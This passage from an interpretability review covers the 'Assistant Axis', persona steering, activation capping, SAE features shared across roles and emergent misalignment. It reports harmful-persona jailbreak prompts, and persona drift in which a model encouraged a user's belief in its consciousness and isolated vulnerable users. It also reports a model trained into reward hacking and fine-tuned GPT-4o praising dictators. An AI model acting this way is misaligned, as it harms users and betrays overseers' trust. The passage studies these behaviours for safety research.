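Each figure is a correlation between two models' lists of cosines, with one cosine per role. In Qwen and Llama, the second component has the swarm and the hive at one end and the teenager and the procrastinator at the other, so it seems to separate collective beings from individuals. Gemma's second component separates informal roles, such as chef and bartender, from systematic ones, such as theorist. The third component looks like empathetic versus blunt in Qwen, passionate versus robotic in Llama and perhaps solitary versus relational in Gemma. These labels come from reading the roles at either end, and Lu and colleagues did not test them by steering.

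Some of the disagreement may come from the method. When two components explain similar amounts of variance, a small change in the data can swap or mix them. Two models could then share the same few dimensions but have the second and third in a different order. Agreement also depends on which vectors are analysed. When the researchers repeated the analysis with vectors for 240 traits, all the correlations for the first three components were at least 0.70, including those involving Gemma.

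### The Assistant at the edge of the map

Lu and colleagues next projected the default Assistant's mean activation onto the components. On a scale from 0 to 1, where the ends are the two most extreme roles, the Assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component. It was fairly ordinary on the next nine, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. The generalist was among the roles closest to the Assistant in all three models. The most distant roles included the fool and the zealot in Gemma and Llama, and the poet and the pirate in Qwen.

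The first component therefore seems to measure how much a character resembles the Assistant. To measure this directly, the researchers defined the Assistant Axis as a contrast vector:

Assistant Axis = (mean activation of the default Assistant) − (mean of the fully role-playing role vectors)

The axis had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer, and more than 0.60 at every other layer. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is very close for a space with thousands of dimensions, but the two directions are not interchangeable.

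Lu and colleagues recommend the contrast vector because the first component may represent something else in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of their three main models, the default Assistant did not lie at either end of the first component. This is an exception to the claim that likeness to the Assistant is the main difference between characters. The contrast vector avoids this problem only because one can always subtract one average from another, so the researchers still had to show that the resulting direction affects behaviour.

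### The influence of the roles and the judge

The results of principal component analysis depend on which roles are in the list. A list of 275 professions would have no ghosts or leviathans at the far end, and its first component might separate manual work from office work. The list also reflects what one chat model, Claude Sonnet 4, produces as a varied set of roles, and that model is itself an assistant. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the list is probably incomplete and that their prompts did not elicit every role perfectly.

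The Assistant Axis seems less sensitive than the components to the exact selection of roles. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B from a random sample of 30 roles and 50 questions. Their axis had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the 0.969 between two of their own runs. But they drew the sample from the original list, so this doesn't show whether a different list would give a similar axis. In a harder test, they used the persona vector method to contrast the Assistant with just five roles from the far end of the axis, and the cosine with the published axis fell to 0.831.

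A different problem comes from the judge, which counted a response as fully role-playing only if the model did not mention being an AI. The axis uses only these responses for its role-playing end, while default responses can contain phrases such as "as an AI". The axis could therefore partly track whether a text mentions being an AI. It may also partly track style. Yoo and colleagues used a method that estimates which words a direction makes a model more likely to produce. In 26 of 31 languages, the word most closely tied to the Assistant end was "recommendations" or "policies", while Chinese literary terms dominated the other end. Some of the distance between a consultant and a bard may therefore reflect the different styles of reports and poems.

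Other researchers have since adapted the method. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) applies the 275-role protocol to a smaller model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, and requires at least 50 fully in-role responses per role rather than ten. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar contrast between the Assistant and its personas to measure the effects of steering.

In a five-week project for a course by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, Asude Demir looked for the axis in SAE features instead of raw activations. Demir used a newer model, Gemma 3 27B, with a public dictionary of about 65,000 features for layer 40, and built an interactive tool for browsing each role's features. Principal component analysis of the roles' feature profiles again put assistant-like roles at one end of the first component and theatrical ones at the other. Demir also saw the conversation move along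 this direction in transcripts like those Lu and colleagues used to study persona drift.

This result extends the finding to another model and another way of describing its activations. It is not fully independent evidence, because an SAE learns to reconstruct the same residual stream, and a difference large enough to dominate the activations should usually also appear in the features. Demir's comparison is also descriptive, in that it shows that the roles fall in a familiar order but not that changing these features would change the persona. Its main advantage is that a user can look up which features make up the difference between two roles, such as the Assistant and a pirate. A single contrast vector does not provide that breakdown.

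### The axis in 31 languages

Yoo and colleagues extracted a separate Assistant Axis from Qwen 3 32B in each of 31 languages, translating the prompts but keeping the roles and questions the same. The axes for the other 30 languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.743 with the English axis, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

Noise can't explain the low figure for Swahili. The axes from two separate Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886. If the true Swahili and English axes were identical, this much noise would lower their cosine only to about 0.93.

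Languages that are more common on the web tended to have axes closer to the English one. The average cosine with the English axis was 0.846 for the most common group of languages and 0.577 for the least common. The rank correlation between this cosine and a language's share of web pages was 0.774 in Qwen, 0.834 in Gemma 2 27B and 0.482 in Llama 3.3 70B. Chinese was an exception, with a cosine of only 0.621, although it is one of the most common languages on the web and the company behind Qwen is Chinese. Its axis was also the longest of all 31, so the default Assistant and the played roles were further apart in Chinese than in any other language.

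The judge could have caused part of this pattern. It accepted 82% of responses as fully role-playing in the most common languages but only 38% in the least common, so the axes for the least common languages were computed from far fewer responses. However, the trend remained when Yoo and colleagues used all responses. They did not rule out translation problems. Another language model translated all the prompts and no native speakers checked them, so an awkward Swahili prompt, for example, might have led to poor role-playing.

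### The same roles in a base model

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis is a product of post-training using Gemma 2 27B, whose base model is also public. They fed the chat model's responses through the base model, recorded its activations and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cos 

similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model, and the default Assistant again lay at one end of the first.

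In this experiment, the base model only read text that the chat model had written. It may have distinguished a poetic response from a businesslike one without being able to play either character. The result supports the view that the distinctions between roles come from pre-training, but it doesn't show that the base model has an Assistant persona.

Steering gave more direct evidence. The researchers took the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models to steer how they completed sentences such as "My job is to". They collected 400 completions for each sentence at each steering strength. As they steered towards the Assistant, more completions described supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer described a religious purpose. When the sentence began "I would describe myself as", the speakers became friendlier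 and more helpful. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant inherits much from helpful human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. This fits the persona selection model. The axis also seems to capture more than references to being an AI, because adding it to a base model mainly brought out helpful human characters.

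### Steering towards and away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues also steered each chat model along its own version of the axis. They told the models to play one of 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, the models normally still identified themselves as AIs. When steered away from the Assistant, all three more often took on the character completely. For example, Qwen in the role of an economist normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but under steering it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

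Steering along the axis had a similar general effect in all three models, but the new identities differed. Qwen mostly invented human lives, Gemma more often used nonhuman names and voices, and Llama did each equally often. Very strong steering produced a theatrical, mystical style in Llama and Gemma, and sometimes in Qwen.

The researchers also used 1,100 adversarial prompts that assign the model a harmful persona and then ask for something dangerous. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful responses in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the persona. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the harmful responses. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, and refusals became only slightly more common in some models. Steering away from the Assistant made harmful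 responses a little more frequent until the text began to lose coherence. A language model judged the responses, and its judgements matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

### Persona drift in conversations

A model can also move away from the Assistant without anyone assigning it a role, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had three other language models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, something like therapy, and philosophical discussion about AI. Each model under study had 100 conversations of each kind with each simulated user, and each conversation lasted up to 15 turns. The researchers projected the average activation of each turn onto the Assistant Axis.

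Coding conversations stayed close to the Assistant, and writing conversations mostly did too, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users asked for a particular creative voice. Conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness moved much further away in all three models and with all three simulated users.

Drift along the axis seems to depend mostly on the user's latest message rather than build up slowly. The researchers converted 15,000 user messages into vectors that represent their meaning and fitted a regression to predict where the model's reply would fall on the axis. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variance in that position, but only about 10% of the variance in its change since the previous turn. The second figure would be low in any case, because the regression's inputs didn't include the earlier position. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits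 kept the model near the Assistant, while demands to describe its inner experience and accounts of personal distress moved it away. In one conversation that began with an unethical persona, ordinary requests for explanations gradually returned Qwen to the normal range. It then refused the next harmful request about half the time, after consistently complying earlier.

To test whether distance from the Assistant makes harm more likely, the researchers put Qwen in various roles with a harmless first question, then asked a harmful one. The first answer's projection onto the axis had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to the second question. This accounts for 15% to 27% of the variance, so the kind of character matters too. The angel and the demon, for example, are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Near the Assistant end,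 harmful answers were very rare. The axis is therefore better for recognising that a model is behaving normally than for measuring how dangerous it has become.

Behaviour can also change in ways that the axis doesn't explain. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) saved the contexts of real coding sessions at various points and asked models unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. After meaningless filler text of the same length, a model might reply that it has no preferences. After a real session, it was more likely to name Python and give reasons. Using one representative session, they found a difference of at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3 for 17 of 23 models. In a larger set of 57 sessions, the effect was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Its size depended heavily on the judge, and five judges disagreed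 on whether the average effect was positive or negative.

Lu and colleagues saw little movement in the activations during coding. Ding and colleagues checked the connection in Qwen 3 32B by steering it back towards the Assistant along the published axis. The projection onto the axis recovered, but the score for assistant-like answers fell by 0.24 points. They tried only four steering strengths at one layer and did not check separately whether steering had damaged the text. Their score also rewards a model for denying that it has preferences, although a helpful assistant might reasonably recommend Python. This result counts against the idea that the axis controls everything people would call an Assistant persona, but it doesn't contradict the finding that the axis affects role play.

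### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the Assistant could make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Lu and colleagues therefore tried activation capping, which changes the activations only when they fall below a chosen point on the axis:

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the threshold. If the projection h · v is at least τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the projection is lower, the formula raises it to τ. Despite its name, the cap is a lower limit on how Assistant-like the activations can be.

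In the toy model with a pirate and an Assistant, the axis is v = (−0.71, 0, 0.71), and τ is the projection of the Assistant mean, 0.71. The response (2.5, 1, 0.5) has a projection of −1.41, so capping moves it by 2.12 along v, to (1, 1, 2). The response (0.5, 1, 2.5) has a projection of 1.41, which is above τ, so capping doesn't change it.

For the real models, Lu and colleagues tried four thresholds, and one close to the default Assistant's average gave the best balance of safety and ability. They also had to cap several neighbouring layers at once, 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. Harmful responses to the adversarial prompts fell by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's summary of the work), while scores on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. The researchers chose the layers and threshold partly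 for their results on these same tests, so the benefit could be smaller on new prompts. Capping along the first principal component was less effective.

They also replayed several troubling conversations with capping switched on. In one original, a simulated user came to believe they had awakened the model's consciousness, and Qwen encouraged the belief. In others, emotionally vulnerable users withdrew from the people around them, and the model offered itself as a substitute. The capped models were more careful about claims of consciousness and suggested contact with other people. Since the user's messages stayed the same in each replay, these examples don't show how a real person would have reacted to the different answers.

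Yoo and colleagues found that the threshold does not carry over to other languages. They projected Qwen's default state in each of 31 languages onto the English axis at the layers used for capping, and only English was above the English threshold. In the other 30 languages, capping would alter the model's activations even when the model was already in its default state, with the largest changes in the least common languages.

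The direction itself carries over better between languages. Yoo and colleagues gave Qwen an adversarial persona prompt in nine languages and steered it along the axis. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the rate of clearly harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. The English axis and each language's own axis performed similarly at high strength. Steering away from the Assistant with a language's own axis raised the harmful rate by 2.1 percentage points more than steering with the English axis did. Developers could use the English direction for several languages, but they would need to set a separate threshold for each.

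## Which features the Assistant, played roles and story characters share

The Assistant Axis measures how far each role is from the Assistant, but two roles at the same distance may share different traits with it. For example, a robot might share the Assistant's habit of offering help, while a teacher might share its friendly tone. In *Many Are My Names* (August 2026), Adelaide Danilov and three colleagues at the University of Luxembourg looked for shared traits in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google. They split the model's activations into SAE features and compared these across the default Assistant, roles the model plays and stories it writes.

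The model played four roles: Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; an assembly robot in a factory; and Poppy, a dog. The researchers took 100 everyday messages, such as one about a broken luggage handle, and made 75 versions of each by combining 25 emotions with three targets (the model, the user or somebody else). They added emotions because they expected speakers to differ more clearly in emotional exchanges. The Assistant's replies gave 7,500 samples, and the four roles' replies gave another 30,000. The researchers also had the model begin 5,000 stories in which a character expresses one of the emotions, bringing the total to 42,500 samples of 50 tokens each.

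They used public dictionaries of about 65,000 features for layers 9, 17 and 22 of the 34-layer model. They recorded which features were active on the five tokens between the user's message and the reply, on "you" in the message and on "I" in the reply, because information about the speaker seemed likely to collect there.

### From thousands of features to about 200

At these positions, 11,755 features were active at layer 9, 31,357 at layer 17 and 26,364 at layer 22. The researchers applied three filters.

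1. Rare features. A feature had to be active in at least 40% of samples, or 60% for "you" and "I", which can occur several times in one sample. The threshold is low because SAEs often split one feature into two or three, each active in only some of the samples. It seems to apply within a setting, since some surviving features are active only in stories, which make up just 12% of the samples.
2. Uniform features. The researchers removed features that were about equally common for the Assistant, each of the four roles and the stories.
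3. Features that depend on wording. A feature that is active after "You are a dog named Poppy" might represent a played role, or just a message that begins with "You are". The researchers changed this to "You're" or "Respond as". For stories, they changed the instruction to "Tell a story", and in a harder test they gave the model an opening to continue, with no instruction at all. A feature had to stay active in at least 40% of samples under each rewording. The researchers kept story features that failed only the harder test, but analysed them separately.

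The third filter tests features on reworded text as part of the selection, which is unusual in this field. But the reworded text still contains the word "dog", so a feature that tracks that word would pass. A description of an animal that barks and fetches would be a harder test. The filter also doesn't cover features found on "you" and "I".

The researchers then steered the model with each remaining feature, adding or subtracting its direction at twice its highest activation anywhere in the dataset, a strength they chose to make the effects easy to see. Of the 12 new prompts they used, four asked the Assistant about itself, four assigned new roles, such as an elven archivist called Lyra, and four requested stories. Three outputs per prompt in each direction gave 72 texts per feature. Another language model, Qwen-3.7 Max, compared these with unsteered texts and described the effect. A feature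 passed if the effect appeared in at least 10 of 12 texts in at least two of six groups, where a group is one kind of prompt steered in one direction. This left 108, 225 and 196 features at the three layers, which the researchers labelled by hand.

Human annotators checked 191 of the judge's decisions and found it 92% accurate. But they saw the judge's description of the effect before deciding, so they tested whether the effect was present, not whether they would have described it the same way. The judge was also told that a feature does one coherent thing, which encourages tidy labels.

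Passing the steering test means little by itself, because when the researchers steered with 50 random directions at each layer, 72%, 60% and 40% of them also passed. But 69% to 85% of the random directions that passed had no effect consistent enough to label, compared with 21% to 26% of the real features.

### The overlaps

Danilov and colleagues counted a feature as present in a setting if its mean activation there was at least half its highest mean in any setting. A feature with means of 6 for the Assistant, 4 for the roles and 1 for stories counts as present in the first two but not in stories. They left out features that were most active on "you", because story requests don't address anyone in the same way.

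| Layer | Assistant and roles | Roles and stories | Assistant and stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30 | 7 | 1 |
| 17 | 44 | 14 | 7 |
| 22 | 24 | 7 | 4 |

The Assistant therefore seems to have much more in common with the roles than with the stories. But the filter for uniform features makes this contrast look sharper than it is. It uses the normalised entropy

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₆ log p₆) / log 6

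where each p is one category's share of the feature's total frequency. H is 1 for a feature that is equally common in all six categories and 0 for a feature found in only one. The researchers removed everything above 0.95. Suppose a feature is active in every reply by the Assistant and by all four roles. By this formula, it survives only if it is active in fewer than about one story in six. The filter can't create features that the Assistant and the roles share and stories lack, but it does remove features that everyone shares. The table therefore compares what is left after the most common features are gone.

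Many features found only in stories relate to starting a story. About 60% of them disappeared when the model continued an existing opening, so those features probably don't represent the characters.

### Four classes of features

Most of the features with a clear effect fell into four classes.

| Class | Effect of steering | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | more vivid and literary text | 27 | 35 | 30 |
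| Tone | a manner of speaking, such as childlike or gritty | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Concept | words from one subject, such as dogs or machinery | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Assistant-inducing | traits or identity of the Assistant | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Strong steering with a concept feature can be comical. A feature for body parts turned Lyra into the archivist of the "Upper Torse".

The 15 Assistant-inducing features are the main evidence that roles keep part of the Assistant. Four of them, all at layer 9, replace the role with the Assistant, which then comments on how it would play Lyra instead of playing her. Six add one of the Assistant's habits, such as asking whether the user has any questions, while the role keeps its own identity. The other five make a speaker describe itself as an AI or show a similar part of the Assistant's nature. None of the 86 random directions that passed the steering test had an effect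 like these. If random directions had these effects as often as the real features, one would expect three or four cases, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

Some of these features are active in most of the roles' replies, even without steering. The table below gives the percentage of samples in which each feature is active.

| Feature | Assistant | Jamy | Jane | Robot | Poppy | Stories |
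|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being an AI (layer 9) | 94.9 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 98.9 | 47.0 | 21.1 |
| Comforting the user (layer 17) | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Being here to help (layer 17) | 85.4 | 8.4 | 28.5 | 69.3 | 14.2 | 0.1 |
| Being Gemma, made by Google (layer 22) | 86.2 | 11.0 | 22.2 | 67.7 | 28.4 | 0.0 |

Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role keeps a core of the Assistant and adds its own tone and concepts. The number of features present for all five speakers falls from 24 at layer 9 to 20 at layer 17 and 9 at layer 22, so the speakers become more distinct in later layers.

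Part of this core could have another explanation. In the samples, the Assistant and the roles both reply to users, who are often upset, and two thirds of the messages are identical for all five speakers. A feature for comforting the user could be active simply because there is a user to comfort, which there isn't when the model writes a story. One could test this by having a story character answer a distressed friend, or by having the model play someone cruel. The feature for being Gemma is harder to explain this way, since nothing in the message to Poppy calls for it, but it is active in only 28% of Poppy's replies.

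The role most like the Assistant depends on the class of features. For tone and concept features, the researchers divided the share of features present for both the Assistant and a role by the share expected if the two were independent. Jane scored highest, with 1.94 at layer 17 and 2.03 at layer 22, while the robot scored 0.37 at layer 22. But the Assistant-inducing features are most active in the robot. A single axis from the Assistant to other roles would hide this difference.

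### Immersive simulation mode

Suppressing certain narrative features made the text plainer and brought back the Assistant's manner of speaking. The researchers found 11 such features, most of which are almost never active for the default Assistant. They measured how far steering moved the activations along a contrast vector from the Assistant to the roles, then subtracted the movement that random SAE features with the same cosine would produce. For each of the 11 features, the remaining shift at its strongest layer was 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations of the random features' shifts.

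Two of the features, both at layer 9, separate the settings especially well. Feature 4360 is active briefly when a role or story begins, and feature 133 stays active through long stretches of a character's speech. The researchers consider them parts of an "immersive simulation mode", in which the model writes as the character rather than as an assistant portraying one. For example, the character Lyra normally introduced herself with gestures and a description of her velvet robe. When the researchers suppressed feature 133, she answered, "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here."

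The table shows how often these features are active anywhere in a sample, along with a similar feature from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Feature | Assistant | Jamy | Jane | Robot | Poppy | Requested stories | Continued stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4360 | 7.7% | 100% | 98.3% | 90.8% | 96.7% | 100% | 20.5% |
| Gemma 133 | 4.3% | 100% | 45.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 101460 | 0% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 85.8% |

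The model played Jane without feature 133 in more than half of the samples, so the feature can't be necessary for role play. It may represent a theatrical style, which suits a dog or a robot more than an English teacher like Jane. The researchers don't claim that the two features are necessary, sufficient or the only ones involved.

The mode can also appear when nobody has asked for a role or a story. Feature 133 was active in 23% of the Assistant's replies to one kind of message about stress and in 16% of its replies to one kind of angry message. Playful messages had a similar but smaller effect. When a user asked the "wise digital oracle" to settle a quarrel about a shared drive, Gemma began its reply by describing itself adjusting its "digital spectacles". With the feature suppressed, Gemma gave an ordinary reply.

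Steering alone doesn't show that the model depends on these features, and in a preliminary check the researchers found that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they had tied to it. They attribute this to redundancy, since related features and other tokens carry the same information. An update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes another single feature with a similarly strong effect. When asked its age, a Claude Haiku model normally explains that it is an AI. Steering with one feature linked to a preschooler persona, at three times its usual strength, made it answer, "I'm 5 years old!"

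### What recurred in Llama

Danilov and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with dictionaries of about 131,000 features from another research group. Using the same prompts, roles and thresholds, they found 274, 314 and 417 features at layers 7, 15 and 23. The Assistant shared 45, 27 and 34 of them with the roles, but only 0, 2 and 4 with stories. On average, features for the Assistant's habits and nature were active in 74% of the Assistant's samples, 56% of the roles' samples and almost none of the stories. The number of features present for all five speakers again fell with depth, from 45 to 17 to 10.

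The replication is good evidence that the pattern is not peculiar to Gemma or its dictionary. But it used the same four roles and emotional messages, so it can't show whether the pattern holds for other personas. It also used the same filter for uniform features. The researchers matched features by function, meaning when they are active and what steering with them does, and did not show that each of Gemma's features has a counterpart in Llama.

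Immersive simulation mode differed more between Gemma and Llama. Llama's clearest feature for it is at layer 15 and seems to serve the same function as Gemma's pair of features. It was never active for the default Assistant in single replies, including replies to six messages that had made Gemma theatrical. Qwen-3.7 Max then played the user in 24 ten-turn conversations, 12 with an emotional start and 12 with a neutral one. In the emotional conversations, Gemma entered the mode at once, and its feature 133 stayed at about 72% of its usual level in role play. Llama's feature started at zero and reached its role-play level by the fourth turn. Neither model entered the mode in the neutral conversations.

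The researchers connect this to the persona drift that Lu and colleagues measured along the Assistant Axis. However, the simulated user was told to keep up the emotional story and, if anything, deepen the immersion. The feature's gradual rise in Llama may therefore be a response to increasingly immersive messages, which would fit Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest message largely determines a reply's position on the axis. In three of these conversations, Llama repeated safety refusals even though the feature was active, so an active feature does not guarantee the behaviour.

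### How definitions change the overlap

An earlier comparison seems to show more separation between personas. Murugan, in *Persona Subgraphs*, examined eight personas in Gemma-2-2B and found that they shared only 21.3% of their features on average. Each persona had between 620 and 1,369 "signature" features of its own. Murugan found the features with attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output, and measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity:

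J = (features that both personas have) / (features that at least one of them has)

J ranged from 0.159 to 0.271. If two personas have 1,000 features each and share 350, they have 1,650 distinct features between them, so J is 350 / 1,650, or 0.21. The same overlap means that each persona shares 35% of its features with the other.

At layer 9 of Gemma-3-4B-IT, 24 of the 108 selected features (22%) are present for all five speakers. The closeness to Murugan's 21.3% is a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. The 22% is the share of features common to five speakers after filters removed most active features, while Murugan's figure is a Jaccard similarity, which compares two complete sets.

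The definition of "present" matters just as much. The feature for being an AI is active in 74% of Jamy's replies and 77% of Jane's. If a feature counted as present when active in at least 40% of samples, all five speakers would share this one. Under the rule that Danilov and colleagues use for overlaps, only the Assistant and the robot have it, because its mean activation for Jane is slightly less than half of the Assistant's. They cite it as one of the features that show a common core, although its average over the four roles is only 43% of the Assistant's mean, too low to count as shared between the Assistant and role play.

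*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) treats a persona as a sparse part of the network rather than a set of SAE features, and isolates it with a mask that switches the rest off. We can't tell whether personas are mostly alike or mostly distinct by comparing percentages from such different methods. Comparisons that use a single method are more informative, such as those showing that personas share fewer features in late layers than in early ones in both Gemma and Llama.

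### Where in the network personas separate

Murugan's signature features were concentrated in layers 21 to 24, near the end of Gemma-2-2B. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, also found the clearest separation in late layers. They gave three 32-layer chat models (Llama 3 8B, Granite 7B and Mistral 7B) statements that fit or did not fit one of 14 personality traits, ethical theories or political views. They then applied principal component analysis to the activations at the last token of each statement.

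The two groups of statements were furthest apart in the final third of the layers. For agreeableness in Llama 3, the distance between the centres of the groups rose from 0.40 at layer 1 to 27.6 at layer 31. Much of this increase may come from the residual stream vectors getting longer as each layer adds to them. The silhouette score, which compares distances within groups to distances between them and so doesn't depend on the overall scale of the vectors, rose less, from 0.50 to 0.79.

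Cintas and colleagues then searched Llama 3's last layer for the coordinates that best distinguished each persona. The five ethical personas shared 17.6% of the layer's 4,096 coordinates, the four political ones 9.4%, and the five personality traits 7.6%. These are shares of the whole vector, so they aren't comparable with Murugan's figure. The models also only read statements such as "I am quiet and don't socialize much", rather than playing people who might make them. The experiment shows where the difference between such statements is easy to detect, which may not be where the model uses it to play a persona.

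Activation patching can test more directly whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another and measure how the output changes. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) gave Llama 3.2 1B multiple-choice questions and told it to answer as, for example, a good student or a bad student, changing only one word of the prompt. They picked questions that the model answered correctly as one student and incorrectly as the other, then copied activations from the correct run into the incorrect one.

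The early MLP layers (1 to 3) and the middle attention layers (9 to 11) had the largest effects for all ten pairs of students. Copying the first MLP layer's output at the changed word alone worked nearly as well as copying it at every word. Poonia and Jain conclude that early MLP layers turn the word into a richer representation, which middle attention layers then carry to the answer. Undoing the change at the only word that differs should make the two runs more alike, so part of this result is expected. The effect on behaviour was also small. Across all questions, negative descriptions lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.0027 compared with positive ones. Larger Llama and Qwen models gave broadly similar results, with some additional important layers.

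Other experiments have also found effects in the middle of the network. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studies a version of Qwen3-4B that had learned reward hacking (scoring well on a task without really doing it) under a particular persona. Replacing its activations at a single layer with those of the model without that training reduced reward hacking when the layer was roughly between 11 and 19 of 36, but not when it was earlier or later.

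In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tracked contrast vectors for six traits, including evil, humour and passion, across layers. Each trait's direction changed gradually in early layers, turned sharply at one attention layer and then stayed nearly constant. The sharp turn came at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B (about 70% of the depth), except for hallucination, and at layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (44%). An attention layer consists of many heads, which work in parallel and add up their outputs. In each model, three heads contributed most of the new direction, and the same few heads were involved in all six traits. Steering only those heads strengthened the traits with less damage to the text than steering the whole residual stream. Since the turn came at such different depths in the two models, a layer number, or even a relative depth, from one model is a poor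 guide to another.

*Tracing the Persona Circuit* describes the model as first gathering clues about the requested character, then combining them into a stable intention, and finally turning that intention into words. This sequence would fit most of these results. The paper attributes drift to the requested character being present in the model but too weak to overcome the default Assistant. If the sequence is right, late layers could separate personas most clearly because those layers are close to choosing different words, even if the decisive steps happen earlier.

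### Personas spread over the prompt

A persona also has a location along the text. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied prompts that combine a persona with a task, such as Karl Marx writing a haiku about Monday mornings. From four versions of each prompt, with and without the persona and the task, Xu calculated the effect of each on the activations and tested whether the effects simply add up:

activation with both ≈ baseline + persona effect + task effect

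Near the start of the answer, in early and middle layers, the model's activation is nearly the sum of a persona component and a task component. Replacing the real activation with this sum hardly changed the next ten tokens. The result held for 48 combinations of persona and task, and in both Gemma and Qwen models.

Xu then checked 24 longer answers from Gemma-2-2B-IT for words typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for an engineer. These words appeared in 16 answers without intervention, in 14 when the sum replaced the real activation at the prompt's last token in one layer, and in 15 when Xu instead subtracted the persona effect there. Only one answer contained them when the prompt lacked the persona's description. The activation at that point therefore matters little for longer answers, which explains why replacing it with the sum lowered the count only slightly. Adding the persona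 effect to a prompt without the description barely moved the output towards the persona, even at nine layers at once.

The model can apparently recover the persona from the description. Each attention layer stores a key vector and a value vector for every token processed, in what is called the K/V cache. At later tokens, attention uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and then retrieves their values. Removing a direction at one token leaves the rest of the cache intact.

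Sun, Lu and colleagues (September 2026) changed the key-value cache directly in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer as Nurse Reyes, a terse emergency-room veteran, and asked what had killed a sourdough starter. As the model wrote, they replaced the keys and values in some layers with those from a run in which it answered as Priya, an anxious coding-bootcamp student.

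They measured how far the layer 28 activations had moved towards Priya, with positive numbers meaning closer to Priya than to Reyes. They also counted words typical of Priya, such as "um" and "oh no", and divided the number of different words by the total number of words. A low ratio means the text is repetitive.

| Layers replaced | Position at layer 28 | Priya's words per 100 | Different words / all words |
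|---|---|---|---|
| 9–20 | +3.83 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21–31 | +4.09 | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| All | +3.96 | 24.8 | 0.65 |

Replacing layers 1 to 8 left the answer fluent but almost free of Priya's words, and the position at layer 28 stayed on Reyes's side, at −1.38. The other three interventions moved the activations at layer 28 by nearly the same amount, so they would look equally successful from that layer alone. However, only replacing the middle layers produced Priya's manner without much repetition. Replacing all layers led to phrases such as "three months, three months, three months".

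Sun and colleagues also report that the replaced values closely match Priya's in every group of layers, but this is true by construction because they copied the values from Priya's run. The position at layer 28 is better evidence, although replacing layers 21 to 31 changes layer 28 itself. The copied cache also contains the words Priya had already written, so the researchers ran a control in which both personas processed the same words. The activations still moved towards Priya, by 3.60 for the middle layers, so the borrowed words can't be the whole explanation.

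The experiment covers one model, one question and two personas that Sun and colleagues chose because they were unusually far apart. Each intervention was tested on only ten answers of 50 tokens. Word counts are also a rough measure of behaviour, because hesitations and apologies are typical of Priya but could also come from a malfunctioning model. Sun and colleagues therefore rely more on the activations than on the word counts, and they don't claim to have controlled the persona.

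## The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o and its replications

The features in Gemma and Llama distinguished the default Assistant from roles that users requested. Fine-tuning can change the default itself, as it does in emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone doesn't explain it.

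The rate of misaligned answers varies with the questions and the model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48. When Nadaf repeated the code experiment on the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% were misaligned after training on the supposedly harmless security-course version.

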